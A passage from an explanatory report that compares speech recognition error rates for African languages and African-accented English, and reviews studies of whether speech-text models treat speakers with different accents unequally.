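| Yoruba | 93.8% | 27.4% | 32.0% | 17.7% |
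| Hausa | 95.1% | 31.4% | 41.9% | 19.5% |
| Igbo | – | 50.0% | 57.4% | 23.2% |
| Amharic | 165.8% | 57.5% | 23.6% | 27.5% |
| Shona | 110.4% | 70.6% | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Sesotho | – | 161.4% | 64.3% | 19.8% |

Yoruba and Hausa are on Whisper's list of supported languages, but its transcripts in both are nearly useless. Its WER for Yoruba was between 87% and 107% on all five collections that include the language, so the result doesn't depend on one bad collection. MMS had a WER of about 40% in both languages, which shows that the speech was clear enough to transcribe.

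Gemini 3 Flash and Whisper both support Swahili, but Whisper made four times as many errors. Gemini's WER ranged from 9% to 21% across four collections, so its transcripts would need correcting but would usually be readable.

Awobade and colleagues report that word error rates for Yoruba, Hausa and Swahili exceeded 100% in some models that support these languages. The medium version of Whisper had error rates of 214%, 180% and 118%, respectively. The large version stayed below 100% in all three, though the improvement would make little practical difference to a Yoruba speaker. The medium version did worst in Amharic, at 447%, which means that it added an average of at least 3.4 words for every word spoken.

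Only five of the 20 languages (Afrikaans, Arabic, French, Luganda and Swahili) had a WER below 20% with any system other than Sahara.

#### Scores that need a second look

Some of the worst scores may reflect occasional breakdowns more than an inability to recognise the language. Gemini 3 Flash had a WER of 27% in Shona on AfriVox-Medical but almost 100% on FLEURS. In Tswana, its WER was 32% on AfriVox-Medical and 181% on NCHLT, a South African collection. A model that could not recognise Tswana would not get two thirds of the words right on AfriVox-Medical.

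A single transcript that runs on can cause a swing like this. Suppose a test has 100 clips of ten words each. A model has a WER of 25% on 99 of them, about 248 errors, but on the last clip it repeats a phrase until it has added 1,000 words. Its overall WER is about 125%. Awobade and colleagues found that Whisper sometimes repeated itself or filled silences with unrelated words, while the speech-text models tended to paraphrase or to answer questions nobody had asked. They ran each test only once, so it isn't clear how often these faults would recur. Publishing the median clip's error rate beside the overall WER would show whether a few clips were responsible.

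In other cases the test is probably flawed. On Hausa recordings from BibleTTS, a set of Bible readings, six of the seven models had a WER above 100%. They included Sahara and Gemini 3 Flash, which had between 16% and 30% on every other Hausa collection. The most likely explanation is that the transcripts don't match the audio. The seventh model, MMS, has a score of 39.37%, identical to its score on a different Hausa collection, which looks like a copying error. The BibleTTS results also raise the pooled scores, so Gemini 3 Flash's 31.4% for Hausa in the table is higher than its WER on any of the other four collections.

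Ga, a language of Ghana, has the least data in the test, with five clips from one speaker. All the published Ga scores are multiples of 1/55, so the clips probably contain 55 words. Sahara got six of them wrong and Gemini 3 Flash got 41 wrong, but the sample is too small to be a basis for choosing a Ga recogniser.

#### The test maker's own recogniser

Sahara v2 had the lowest WER in 12 of the 20 languages. Three of AfriVox's nine authors work for Intron, which makes Sahara, and the recordings for AfriVox-Medical came through Intron's platform.

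One way to check for a home advantage is to compare Sahara with its strongest rival, Gemini 3 Flash, on recordings from different sources. Ten languages appear in both AfriVox-Medical and FLEURS, which Google researchers helped to create. Sahara beat Gemini in eight of the ten on AfriVox-Medical, but in only five on FLEURS. In Yoruba, Sahara had a lower error rate than Gemini on AfriVox-Medical (16.2% against 24.6%) but a higher one on FLEURS (26.4% against 24.9%).

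A home advantage would produce this pattern, but so could other things. FLEURS is public, so Gemini's training data may include it. Sahara also led in five of six languages on NCHLT, which Intron did not make, although Intron may have trained Sahara on the public part of that collection. Sahara probably recognises speech in these languages well, but an outside group would have to test it on new recordings to establish how well. The conflict of interest matters much less for the comparison between Whisper and Gemini.

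### Languages a model can translate but not transcribe

AfriVox also tested models on translating speech into English. The researchers scored the translations with AfriCOMET-STL, software that scores how closely a translation matches a human one. To check the software, native speakers rated how much of the meaning came through in 50 translations for each of seven languages. The software's scores had an average correlation of 0.70 with these ratings.

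In Swahili, GPT-4o made more transcription errors than Whisper large-v3 (a WER of 74% against 63%) but translated far better, scoring 0.76 against Whisper's 0.42. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.81 on translation. GPT-4o evidently captured much of the meaning of the Swahili speech but failed to transcribe it word for word. Its Yoruba translations scored only 0.36, compared with 0.49 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so its errors in Yoruba were not limited to transcription.

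A speech-text model with a high WER can therefore be a better voice assistant than its score suggests. WER is still the right measure for medical or legal records, where a paraphrase isn't good enough. For that work, Awobade and colleagues recommend a conventional recogniser if one supports the language.

### English with an African accent

For English, AfriVox compares African-accented speech with audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. The WERs below are for Whisper large-v3 and an unspecified version of Gemini.

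| Collection | Type of speech | Whisper large-v3 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | audiobooks | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| NCHLT | short read phrases, South Africa | 10.1% | 14.2% |
| Common Voice | read sentences, African accents | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| Parliaments | debate, four African countries | 19.3% | 21.6% |
| AfriSpeech-200 | medical and general text, read aloud | 26.5% | 28.1% |

Whisper's error rate is 13 times as high on AfriSpeech-200 as on LibriSpeech, and about 10 times as high on the parliamentary recordings. Accent doesn't explain all of the difference, because the recordings also differ from LibriSpeech in subject matter and style. AfriSpeech-200 contains many medical terms, which would cause errors in any accent. In the parliamentary recordings, people speak without a script, interrupt each other and talk over background noise.

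In AfriVox, Awobade and colleagues suggest that models do better on "old" collections (NCHLT and Common Voice) than on "new" ones (AfriSpeech-200 and the parliamentary recordings) partly because the models trained on the old ones. That may be so, but the new collections are also harder, which weakens the argument for leakage. AfriSpeech-200 has been public since 2023, so models could have trained on it too.

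#### Comparing one parliament with another

*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) allows a fairer comparison. It tested 19 systems on about 79 hours of African-accented English, including read medical text, conversation, parliamentary debate and customer service calls. It also lists the open systems' scores on the public test sets of the Open ASR Leaderboard. All five authors work for Intron, so the scores for other companies' systems are more useful than those for Intron's own.

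The leaderboard's sets include speech from the European Parliament and recorded meetings (the AMI collection), which are much closer to African parliamentary debate and conversation than audiobooks are.

| System | LibriSpeech | European Parliament | African parliaments | Meetings (AMI) | African conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| Distil-Whisper v3.5 | 2.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% | 14.6% | 11.5% |
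| Parakeet 0.6B v2 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Canary-Qwen | 1.6% | 5.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 96.6% |

Whisper's error rate is twice as high in the African parliaments as in the European Parliament, and Parakeet's is three times as high. These gaps are still large, but much smaller than the tenfold difference from LibriSpeech. Noise and overlapping speech probably explain part of them.

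In conversation, the gap disappears for three of the four systems. Parakeet has the same WER on African conversations as on AMI meetings, and the two Whisper systems have slightly lower WERs on the African recordings. A modern recogniser can therefore transcribe African-accented conversation about as well as an ordinary meeting. An African accent may still affect accuracy, because AMI has its own difficulties, including many speakers whose first language isn't English.

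Canary-Qwen's 96.6% error rate probably results from the length of the recordings. The African conversations average about eight minutes, while the parliamentary clips average 16 seconds. If a model transcribed only the first 30 seconds of an eight-minute recording, it would miss 94% of the words. Three other speech-text models that did reasonably well on the parliamentary clips also had error rates between 68% and 100% on the conversations. Ashungafac and colleagues cite similar scores on medical conversations as evidence that success on clean English doesn't carry over to accented or specialised speech. But the speakers in parliament also have African accents, so testers should cut the conversations into short clips before attributing the errors to accent.

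#### Names

Nine of the 19 systems did worst on AfriNames, a set of short clips with many African names, numbers and spoken commands, such as requests to transfer money. On these clips, Whisper had a WER of 43%, GPT-4o Transcribe 52% and Microsoft's Azure service 36%, while the first version of Sahara had 8%. A person can often guess a missing word from the rest of a sentence, but not the name of a patient or payee.

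Unfamiliar names may cause more of these errors than accent does. A model whose training text doesn't include a name has to guess its spelling, however clearly the speaker pronounces it. The clips average about five seconds and offer little context. A test could separate the two causes by having the same people read a matching list of common British or American names.

#### Two scores for the same recogniser

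AfriVox and AfriSpeech-MultiBench share authors and some data, and both seem to have tested the same 1.1-billion-parameter version of Parakeet. AfriVox reports a WER of 35.0% on AfriSpeech-200 and 21.9% on the parliamentary recordings, while AfriSpeech-MultiBench reports 28.5% and 27.1%. For this model, AfriSpeech-200 therefore looks much harder than the parliamentary recordings in AfriVox but about as hard in AfriSpeech-MultiBench.

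The studies used different amounts of the parliamentary audio and may have cleaned up the transcripts differently. For example, Ashungafac and colleagues removed filler words and converted number words to digits before scoring. So a five-point difference between scores from two such studies is not good evidence that one model is better or that models have improved.

### New accents on public leaderboards

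The public test sets most used to rank English recognisers contain mostly American and British speech. Ashungafac and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 audit by DiChristofano and colleagues, who tested recognisers on speakers born in 171 countries and found the highest error rates for those from sub-Saharan Africa.

The Open ASR Leaderboard has started to include African accents of English. By March 2026 it compared 86 systems on 12 datasets, according to Srivastav and colleagues. The private datasets that followed in May included Indian English but no African accent. In November, Bezzam (2026) announced the leaderboard's first datasets for Egyptian and Nigerian English in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*.

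The leaderboard has also gained two larger Indian sets, one in Indian English and one in Hindi. Bezzam, Banga and colleagues designed them to reveal differences that an overall WER hides (*The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*). The two sets have 4,888 speakers in total, and no speaker appears in both the public and the private part. If these speakers fell evenly into 50 groups by region or background, each group would have nearly 100 people. Under the assumptions in the previous section, the margin for each group would be about two points.

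Other leaderboards cover more African languages than AfriVox does. UBC NLP's *SimbaBench Leaderboard* (2025) has 61 languages. Microsoft's *PazaBench* compares 52 models on 39 African languages and ranks them for each language. Its test data mixes conversation, read speech and broadcast news. Microsoft's *Paza* describes tests of the company's own recognisers for six Kenyan languages with farmers on everyday mobile phones. But even 61 languages is only about 3% of the more than 2,000 spoken in Africa.

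### Which gaps have narrowed

AfriVox tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash on the same recordings. The newer model had a lower WER in 49 of 55 comparisons, each for one language in one collection. The 55 exclude two comparisons in which the older model's scores exactly match GPT-4o's and are probably copying errors. Some of the results on AfriVox-Medical are below.

| Language | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
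|---|---|---|
| French | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Swahili | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Hausa | 39.6% | 29.7% |
| Yoruba | 54.0% | 24.6% |
| Tswana | 72.8% | 31.7% |
| Igbo | 77.3% | 49.6% |
| Sesotho | 77.6% | 214.1% |

The gap between the error rates for Yoruba and French shrank from 46 to 17 percentage points, and their ratio fell from 6.7 to 3.3. Yoruba improved in all five collections that include it, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to one test. Igbo improved too, but the newer model still got about half the words wrong. The gap between Swahili and French stayed at about eight points.

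WER rose sharply in some of the six exceptions. On FLEURS, Gemini's WER rose from 19% to 49% in Amharic and from 54% to nearly 100% in Shona. But it fell sharply in Amharic on Common Voice and in Shona on AfriVox-Medical, so these rises may again come from a few transcripts that went wrong. A developer who replaces one model with another should still repeat the test for every language, because a model that is better on average can be worse in some languages.

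Models have improved much less on African accents of English. Ashungafac and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same recordings.

| Recordings | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| AfriSpeech-200 | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Conversation | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Parliaments | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Medical conversation | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| Customer service calls | 22.4% | 23.4% |
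| AfriNames | 50.1% | 37.8% |

Only the AfriNames score changed much. This comparison covers a single version update, while the one for African languages covers a longer period, so Gemini 3 Flash may also have improved on English accents.

Parakeet's results are more mixed. Between the 1.1-billion-parameter version and the later, smaller one, WER fell from 27.1% to 18.5% on speech from African parliaments but rose slightly, from 5.5% to 6.0%, on speech from the European Parliament. The gap therefore narrowed from about 22 points to 12.5. On AfriSpeech-200, WER rose slightly, from 28.5% to 30.2%.

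## Testing whether a model treats accents equally once it understands the words

A speech-text model can transcribe two people equally accurately and still treat them differently. It receives the sound of each voice along with the words, so an accent could change its advice or scores without changing the word error rate. The risk is most serious where software judges people. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), some companies use AI to score interview answers for clarity, keywords or sentiment, and schools use voice AI for oral reading tests.

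### Same words, different voices

Sociolinguists have long used matched-guise experiments, in which people judge the same message in different accents. To test a model in the same way, evaluators give it the same prompts in voices with different accents, check that it recognised the words, and compare its responses. The wording of the prompts must not hint at who is speaking, because the model could react to the hint instead of the accent.

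The voices can be produced by cloning, in which software imitates a person from a short recording and reads any text in that voice. Cloning keeps the wording identical and costs little, but the copy may weaken the accent or add faults of its own. *CodecMOS-Accent* gives reason for concern because its listeners rated their own accent as more natural only when the test included synthetic speech. The suggested explanation is that most speech generators were trained mainly on US English and so sound more natural to Americans.

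The alternative is to recruit speakers, who have real accents but also differ in age, reading speed and microphone. Recruiting many people per accent averages out most of these differences, unless one whole group has worse equipment.

To check recognition, testers can ask the model to transcribe every clip and compare the WERs by accent. A stricter check keeps only the prompts that the model transcribed perfectly in every accent. Even this doesn't prove equal understanding, because transcribing a question and answering it are different tasks. Testers can also give the model the same prompts in writing to see how it responds without a voice.

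The number of speakers limits the precision of these comparisons, as it does for error rates. Suppose a model scores interview answers from 1 to 5, and its average scores for different speakers of one accent have a standard deviation of 0.3. The gap between two accents would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way with one voice per accent, and about 0.26 with ten. A half-point gap could easily be due to chance with one voice per accent, but not with ten.

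### Interviews, presentations and English tests

*The Cost of Sounding Different*, a University of Washington study presented at the EMNLP conference in October 2026, applied this design to situations where people are scored on how they speak. The researchers tested four models on job interviews, presentations and English tests in five accents. They used synthetic voices and then 52 human speakers, so the gaps in scores are less likely to be due to faults in the synthetic speech.

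Models transcribed speech that they had described as hard to understand, so a low clarity rating doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the words. The rating might predict how human listeners would cope, or reflect an association between certain accents and poor communication. Either way, an employer who read "hard to understand" in a report would probably take it as a fact about the candidate.

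Whether a score gap between accents is a fault depends on the task. An English test may legitimately score pronunciation, so testers would need ratings from trained examiners to tell whether the model's penalty is too large. In an interview scored on the content of the answers, any consistent gap between accents is a fault.

### Advice in 2,880 interactions

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested whether a speaker's accent affects the quality of the advice a model gives. They wrote 40 questions covering eight everyday situations and made a second version of each with hesitations. Using one male and one female cloned voice for each of six English accents, they produced 960 spoken prompts and gave them to three models.

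Gemini 3 Flash then rated the text of each of the 2,880 answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, formality, condescension and how capable a user it seemed written for. The model had no information about who had asked. None of the four ratings differed significantly by accent. Accent explained about 0.2% of the variation in helpfulness ratings.

Many answers scored 3, so this scale may have been too coarse to reveal small differences. The researchers therefore had Gemini compare pairs of answers to the same question. Gemini judged each pair twice, once in each order, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. Answers to the Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192 (p = 0.007). For respectfulness, 88% of the comparisons were ties, so the models were about equally polite to everyone.

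This evidence is weaker than the p-value makes it look. The Eastern European accent was singled out because it came last of six, and correcting for that would raise p to about 0.04. The 450 comparisons involving the accent, including ties, reuse the same 90 answers, so they aren't independent.

#### Human and machine judges

The researchers also asked 18 people to pick the most and least helpful of four answers, again without knowing the accents. To analyse the choices, they gave each accent *a* a worth $\pi_a$, such that the probability of preferring its answer to that of accent *b* is

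$$\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_a + \pi_b}$$

The estimated worth was 0.202 for US English and 0.114 for the Eastern European accent, so people would prefer the answer to the American voice about 64% of the time. This difference was significant, as was a smaller one between US English and the Chinese accent. When Gemini made similar choices among six answers, the worths ranged only from 0.151 to 0.184. No accent differed significantly from US English, and even with the largest gap between any two accents, Gemini would prefer the answer with the higher worth only 55% of the time.

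Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that machine judges detect the direction of the bias but underestimate its size. This is plausible, since people and Gemini picked the same worst answer in 61% of the 44 sets that both judged. But people chose from four answers and Gemini from six. There were also 420 human rankings and only 238 from Gemini, so the larger sample may explain some of the difference in significance. A tester who relies on a machine judge should at least have people check some of the results before reporting that there is no bias.

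The human ranking doesn't simply favour standard accents. Indian English came first, ahead of US English, while southern British English came fourth.

#### One voice per group

The largest gap in the ratings was between women with different accents. Answers to the Eastern European woman's voice averaged 3.15 for helpfulness, compared with 3.62 for the southern British woman's. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues interpret this as accent and gender combining to increase the disadvantage. But each group consists of a single cloned voice, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of accent from that of the individual speaker or faults in the cloning.

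The transcript check also failed for one model, LFM2-Audio. It had the widest spread in helpfulness, 0.59 points between southern British and Eastern European voices. Its WER was 57.4% on the Eastern European voices, nearly four times as high as on the southern British ones, so it may have given worse advice because it misheard more words. The WER may overstate the mishearing, though, because the model sometimes answered instead of transcribing. The other two models, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, transcribed the Eastern European voices more accurately than any others, with a WER of 5.8% each, so misheard words are a less likely explanation for any disadvantage in their answers.

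### Stories and shopping advice for real speakers

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on human recordings and examined the content of their answers rather than the quality. The models suggested hobbies for the speaker, wrote a story about an imaginary person, profiled a shopper, assessed an actor and reviewed a job candidate. A language model then extracted details such as occupations and hobbies from the answers. A human checker agreed with 97.2% of the 2,280 details sampled.

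For each detail, the researchers compared how often each value occurred among speakers of each accent. If $P_g(v)$ is the share of group *g* that received value *v*, $\bar{P}(v)$ is the average share across groups and *G* is the number of groups, the score is

$$\text{nTVD} = \frac{100}{1 - 1/G} \times \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|P_g(v) - \bar{P}(v)\right|$$

The score is 0 when all groups receive the same mix of answers and 100 when they have no answers in common. If a model suggested cooking to 60% of one group and 40% of another, and hiking to everyone else, the score would be 20.

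The accent recordings came from two collections. In the Speech Accent Archive, 406 people from six first-language groups each read the same paragraph once. In L2-ARCTIC, 24 people, four from each of six first-language groups, each read the same 400 sentences. The table gives the average score for each task and the number of models, out of 12, with a significant effect.

| Task | Archive: score | Archive: models | L2-ARCTIC: score | L2-ARCTIC: models |
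|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 12.3 | 6 | 8.3 | 7 |
| Profile a shopper | 11.7 | 3 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Write a story | 9.9 | 6 | 6.0 | 7 |
| Assess an actor | 8.3 | 3 | 4.6 | 9 |
| Review a candidate | 2.3 | 1 | 2.0 | 7 |

The tasks rank in the same order on both collections, and the model DeSTA had the highest average score on both. The significant results overlap much less. Of the 60 combinations of model and task, 19 were significant on the Archive and 38 on L2-ARCTIC, but only 13 on both, which is about the 12 expected if the two sets of results were unrelated. Different first languages may explain part of this, since French and Russian speakers appear only in the Archive, and Hindi and Vietnamese speakers only in L2-ARCTIC.

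The scores are also hard to interpret on their own, because chance differences between groups always push them above zero. A perfectly fair model that gave each speaker one of ten equally common hobbies at random would score about 16 with about 68 answers per accent, as in the Archive, and about 3 with 1,600 per accent, as in L2-ARCTIC. This is why the small Qwen2.5-Omni's score of 14.2 for hobbies on the Archive was not significant, while a score of 2.2 for stories on L2-ARCTIC was.

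Lin and colleagues rightly tested for significance at the level of speakers. They randomly reassigned whole speakers to accents 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data produced a score at least as high as the real data did.

A significant score shows that the answers differ, but one group's answers aren't necessarily worse. Both collections, as used here, contain only people whose first language isn't English, so the results can show that a model treats Korean and Spanish speakers differently from each other, but not whether it treats either group differently from Americans.

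The low scores for reviewing candidates are only mildly reassuring. On the Archive, four models scored zero, which means the extracted assessments didn't vary by accent. But the speakers read a set paragraph instead of answering an interview question, so the models had little to assess.

### Multiple-choice questions

Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, found much less sensitivity to accent. Their test, BiasInEar, turns 400 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and general knowledge into speech in English, Chinese and Korean. They rewrote formulas and symbols so they could be read aloud, then had Google's Gemini speech generator read the questions. Each question had 28 versions, which combined seven accents, a male and a female voice, and two orders of the answer options.

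To catch faulty audio, the researchers transcribed every clip with Whisper and Omnilingual ASR and kept the lower of the two error rates for each clip. About 91% of the English clips had no errors. People then listened to a sample of the clips with errors and judged more than four fifths of the English ones correct, which means the speech recognisers had made many of the apparent errors.

The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of nine models tested, averaged over both voices and both orders.

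| Language | Accent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | American | 80.1% |
| English | Indian | 79.5% |
| English | British | 79.4% |
| Chinese | Beijing | 63.8% |
| Chinese | Northeastern | 62.1% |
| Korean | Seoul | 62.7% |
| Korean | Jeolla | 61.1% |

Accuracy differed by at most 0.7 points among the three English accents, but was about 17 points higher in English than in Chinese. Reversing the order of the options lowered accuracy by an average of 2.6 points, and by as much as 6.75 points for one voice. Wei and colleagues report a similar pattern across the nine models, whose answers stayed fairly consistent when only the accent or gender changed.

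### Why the results disagree

The choice of models explains little of the disagreement between BiasInEar and VIBE. The models tested in both include Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the same two small Gemma models. The task seems to matter more. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, so an accent has to shift the model's preferences a long way to change its answer. When someone asks for a hobby, dozens of answers are equally good, so a slight shift can be enough. Even within one study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's scores varied by task. On the Archive recordings, it scored 22.5 for suggesting hobbies, the highest of the 12 models, and zero for reviewing candidates.

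A model can treat accents unequally even on questions that have right answers. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two commercial voice models on spoken comprehension questions, using the same wording in different voices. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones. The other model scored 94.6% and 89.8%. Both error rates nearly doubled, though misheard words could account for some of the extra mistakes.

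The accents may be one reason for the different result. BiasInEar's English accents are American, British and Indian, with none typical of people who learned English as a foreign language. Its voices may also not have had the accents requested, because the researchers asked for them in a written prompt instead of cloning real speakers. *Beyond Controllability* (2026) tested seven speech generators that take such prompts. All seven produced North American accents reliably, but at least four did worse than chance for South Asian accents. If BiasInEar's "Indian" voices sounded partly American, the test would understate the effect of an Indian accent. Its listeners checked that the speech was accurate and intelligible, but those checks don't show whether the voices had the requested accents.

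The measures differ too. BiasInEar counts right answers, VIBE counts any change in content, and Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked which answer was more helpful. A model that recommended chess to one group and cooking to another could score badly on VIBE while giving both groups equally helpful advice. A finding of no effect applies only to the voices tested, a limit that *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) states for its own results on models that judge speech.

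Asking a model to name the speaker's accent cannot replace these tests. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026), GPT Realtime 2 named the correct accent in at most one of 15 attempts per speaker. Yet this appears to be the same OpenAI model that made nearly twice as many errors for Mandarin-accented voices. Qwen3.5-Omni Plus correctly named an Indian speaker's accent in 13 of 15 attempts but never identified the Mandarin speaker's.

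### Coverage, text or later training

None of these studies varied a model's training data, so none can establish why accents affect its answers. Thin coverage of an accent is a plausible cause. If a model has seldom received spoken questions in an accent, its audio encoder's output may represent the words less clearly, even when it is good enough for a correct transcript, and the answers would probably be vaguer. In the 2,880 interactions, the judge's most common complaint about unhelpful answers was that they lacked specific or practical advice, and they were only about half as long as the good ones. However, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni recognised the Eastern European voices especially well, which would be unexpected if coverage of that accent were thin.

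The Washington researchers linked the score gaps to acoustic distance, a measure of how much speech differs in sound. Poor training coverage could explain this link, because a model has usually had less training on unusual pronunciation, but prejudice could explain it equally well, since a stronger accent is also easier to notice and penalise.

A model could also have learned prejudice from text, since chatbots show bias in response to writing, which missing recordings can't explain. *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (Burke, 2025) reports that chatbots attached stereotypes to people who write in dialect in nearly all the tests it describes. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) reports a similar result for dialects of English. *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting* (Agbeleoba) found that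 GPT-4 rated news text in Nigerian English as less professional than standard versions, but it used only four samples and an old model.

Results for written dialect may not carry over to accent, because the words in a same-words test contain no dialect. The model would have to connect the sound of a voice with what it had read about the people who speak that way. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) show how to look for such associations without changing the voice. They paired identical recordings of native speakers with different faces, asked models to rate the speakers' proficiency, and found a bias that differed between English and Korean. Because the recordings were identical, thin speech coverage can't fully explain that bias.

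Later training could add prejudice or remove it. Developers often train models on human ratings. People tend to discount ideas they hear in a foreign accent without realising it, according to ASU News' *Why the voice behind the message changes how we perceive it* (2026), so a model trained to imitate their ratings of speech could learn to do the same. But training a model to answer spoken questions as it answers written ones, as Qwen's developers did, should reduce the influence of the voice.

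VIBE includes one relevant pair of models, Step-2-mini and its base version, which has had less of this later training. Averaged over the five tasks, Step-2-mini had a higher accent score than the base version on the Archive (7.7 against 6.3) but a lower one on L2-ARCTIC (2.7 against 4.2). Given how much chance affects these scores, the comparison doesn't favour either possibility.

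## Finding out whether missing data is the cause

A model may transcribe a variety badly because its training data included too little of that speech, but other problems can cause the same high error rate and need different fixes. For example, collecting new training recordings is an expensive way to help speakers whose language the software misidentifies, and it won't fix a test whose transcripts are wrong. The table lists seven possible causes and a check for each, with the cheapest checks first.

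| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Faulty reference transcripts | Listen to the worst clips and correct the references |
| Unstandardised spelling | Rescore with several accepted spellings |
| Wrong language identification | Set the language by hand and repeat the test |
| Worse recordings | Compare clips of similar sound quality |
| Faster or more casual speech | Compare clips of similar speed, length and style |
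| Unfamiliar words or grammar | Compare identical phrases, and test the text on a language model |
| Too little training speech | Train the same model with and without the speech |

The standard variety should go through every check too, because a correction that lowers both error rates equally leaves the gap as it was.

### Reading the errors

Listening to 50 or 100 clips while reading both transcripts takes an afternoon. It exposes wrong reference transcripts, such as the probable mismatch in AfriVox's Hausa Bible readings, and shows whether spelling accounts for many of the errors.

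For a dialect, the tester also needs to know whether the references are in the dialect or in the standard language. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) compared recognisers' output with both kinds. The difference between the two sets of references seemed to limit the error rates measured against the dialect ones. This is probably because the recognisers wrote Standard German, which counts as wrong against a dialect transcript even if the model identified every word correctly. Testers can estimate this effect without running a model by scoring the standard references against the dialect ones.

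Counting added words separately can also change the diagnosis. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Whisper on 511 clips of Indian-accented English. The last column gives the WER without the added words.

| Model | WER | Added words | WER without added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 17.6% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Whisper medium | 13.2% | 1.5% | 11.7% |
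| Whisper large-v3 | 19.0% | 9.6% | 9.4% |

The largest model had the highest WER, even though it got more of the spoken words right than the other two, because it added 495 words nobody said. Many came from loops, as when it repeated "the 1st day of" over and over in one transcript. On American and Canadian accents, it added words at a rate of 1% or less. More Indian English in the training data might prevent the loops, but a setting that cuts off repeated output would be much easier to try first.

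### Setting the language

A model that misidentifies the spoken language may write its transcript in the wrong language. According to *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026), Whisper identified Midwestern American speech as English every time, but Malaysian-accented English only 61.4% of the time. If setting the language by hand sharply lowers the error rate, misidentification caused much of the gap.

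Keren and colleagues measured the effect for Omnilingual ASR. They trained a model that received a code for the language and script with half of its training samples, then tested it with and without the code. The figures are average character error rates (CERs).

| Test | Without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| FLEURS | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Omnilingual ASR Corpus | 13.7% | 13.4% |
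| Babel | 19.4% | 19.3% |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| MMS-lab | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A comparison model that never received codes in training had a CER of 11.3% on Common Voice and 7.9% on FLEURS. The gains came mostly from clips that the model would have transcribed in the wrong language or script without the code. On Common Voice, the code removed a third of the errors, but on four of the other tests it made almost no difference. A result from one collection therefore doesn't show how much the code would help on another. These results are averages over whole languages, and the effect may be larger for an accent that language identifiers often get wrong.

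### Recordings and speaking style

A group with worse microphones will have a higher error rate even if the model handles its accent well. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) reports an example from CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African Americans. Whisper had a WER of 56% on interviews from Princeville, a small town in North Carolina, but only 25% to 27% on two sets from Georgia. The Princeville interviews were on magnetic tape, but on 316 utterances by Princeville residents in a professionally recorded documentary, Whisper's WER was 29.3%.

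Some of the improvement may have other causes, since people may speak more carefully for a film and its editors may have chosen the clearest speakers. Li and colleagues also found that language models trained on the other sets were unusually poor at predicting the wording of the Princeville interviews. Still, a difference of nearly 27 points between two sets of recordings from one town is a strong reason to check the audio quality before blaming the training data.

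Software can estimate the noise in each clip, which lets a tester compare the two groups at similar noise levels. Moderate noise may not explain much of the gap between them. For the largest Omnilingual ASR model, Keren and colleagues found that errors rose steeply only in about the noisiest 1% of clips, and that noise affected languages with little training data no more than others. Long silences are also worth trimming. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence a quarter as long as each clip, the small Whisper model's WER more than quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones.

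Speaking style can also produce a gap. *Decoding disparities* tested recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients at home. Amazon's general system had a WER of 86% on turns of fewer than five words and 37% on turns of more than 11, mainly because it assigned words to the wrong speaker, even when it had recognised them correctly. If one group gives shorter answers or interrupts more, its error rate will be higher for reasons unrelated to accent. Comparing turns of similar length and speed (in words per second) removes most of this effect and requires no new recordings.

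### Separating sound from wording

In the classic diagnosis of a gap, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They chose 2,141 snippets from each group, with similar lengths and mixes of age and gender. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The companies have since replaced their systems, so these figures are out of date, but the method is still useful.

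Recognisers at the time had an acoustic model, which matched sounds to words, and a separate language model, which estimated which words were likely to follow each other. To find out which model caused the gap, the researchers first checked vocabulary. The vocabulary of Google's system included at least 98.7% of the words that Black speakers used and 98.6% of those that white speakers used, so missing words could not explain the gap.

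They could not inspect the companies' language models, so they tested three public ones on the human transcripts. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that the model considers plausible at each point:

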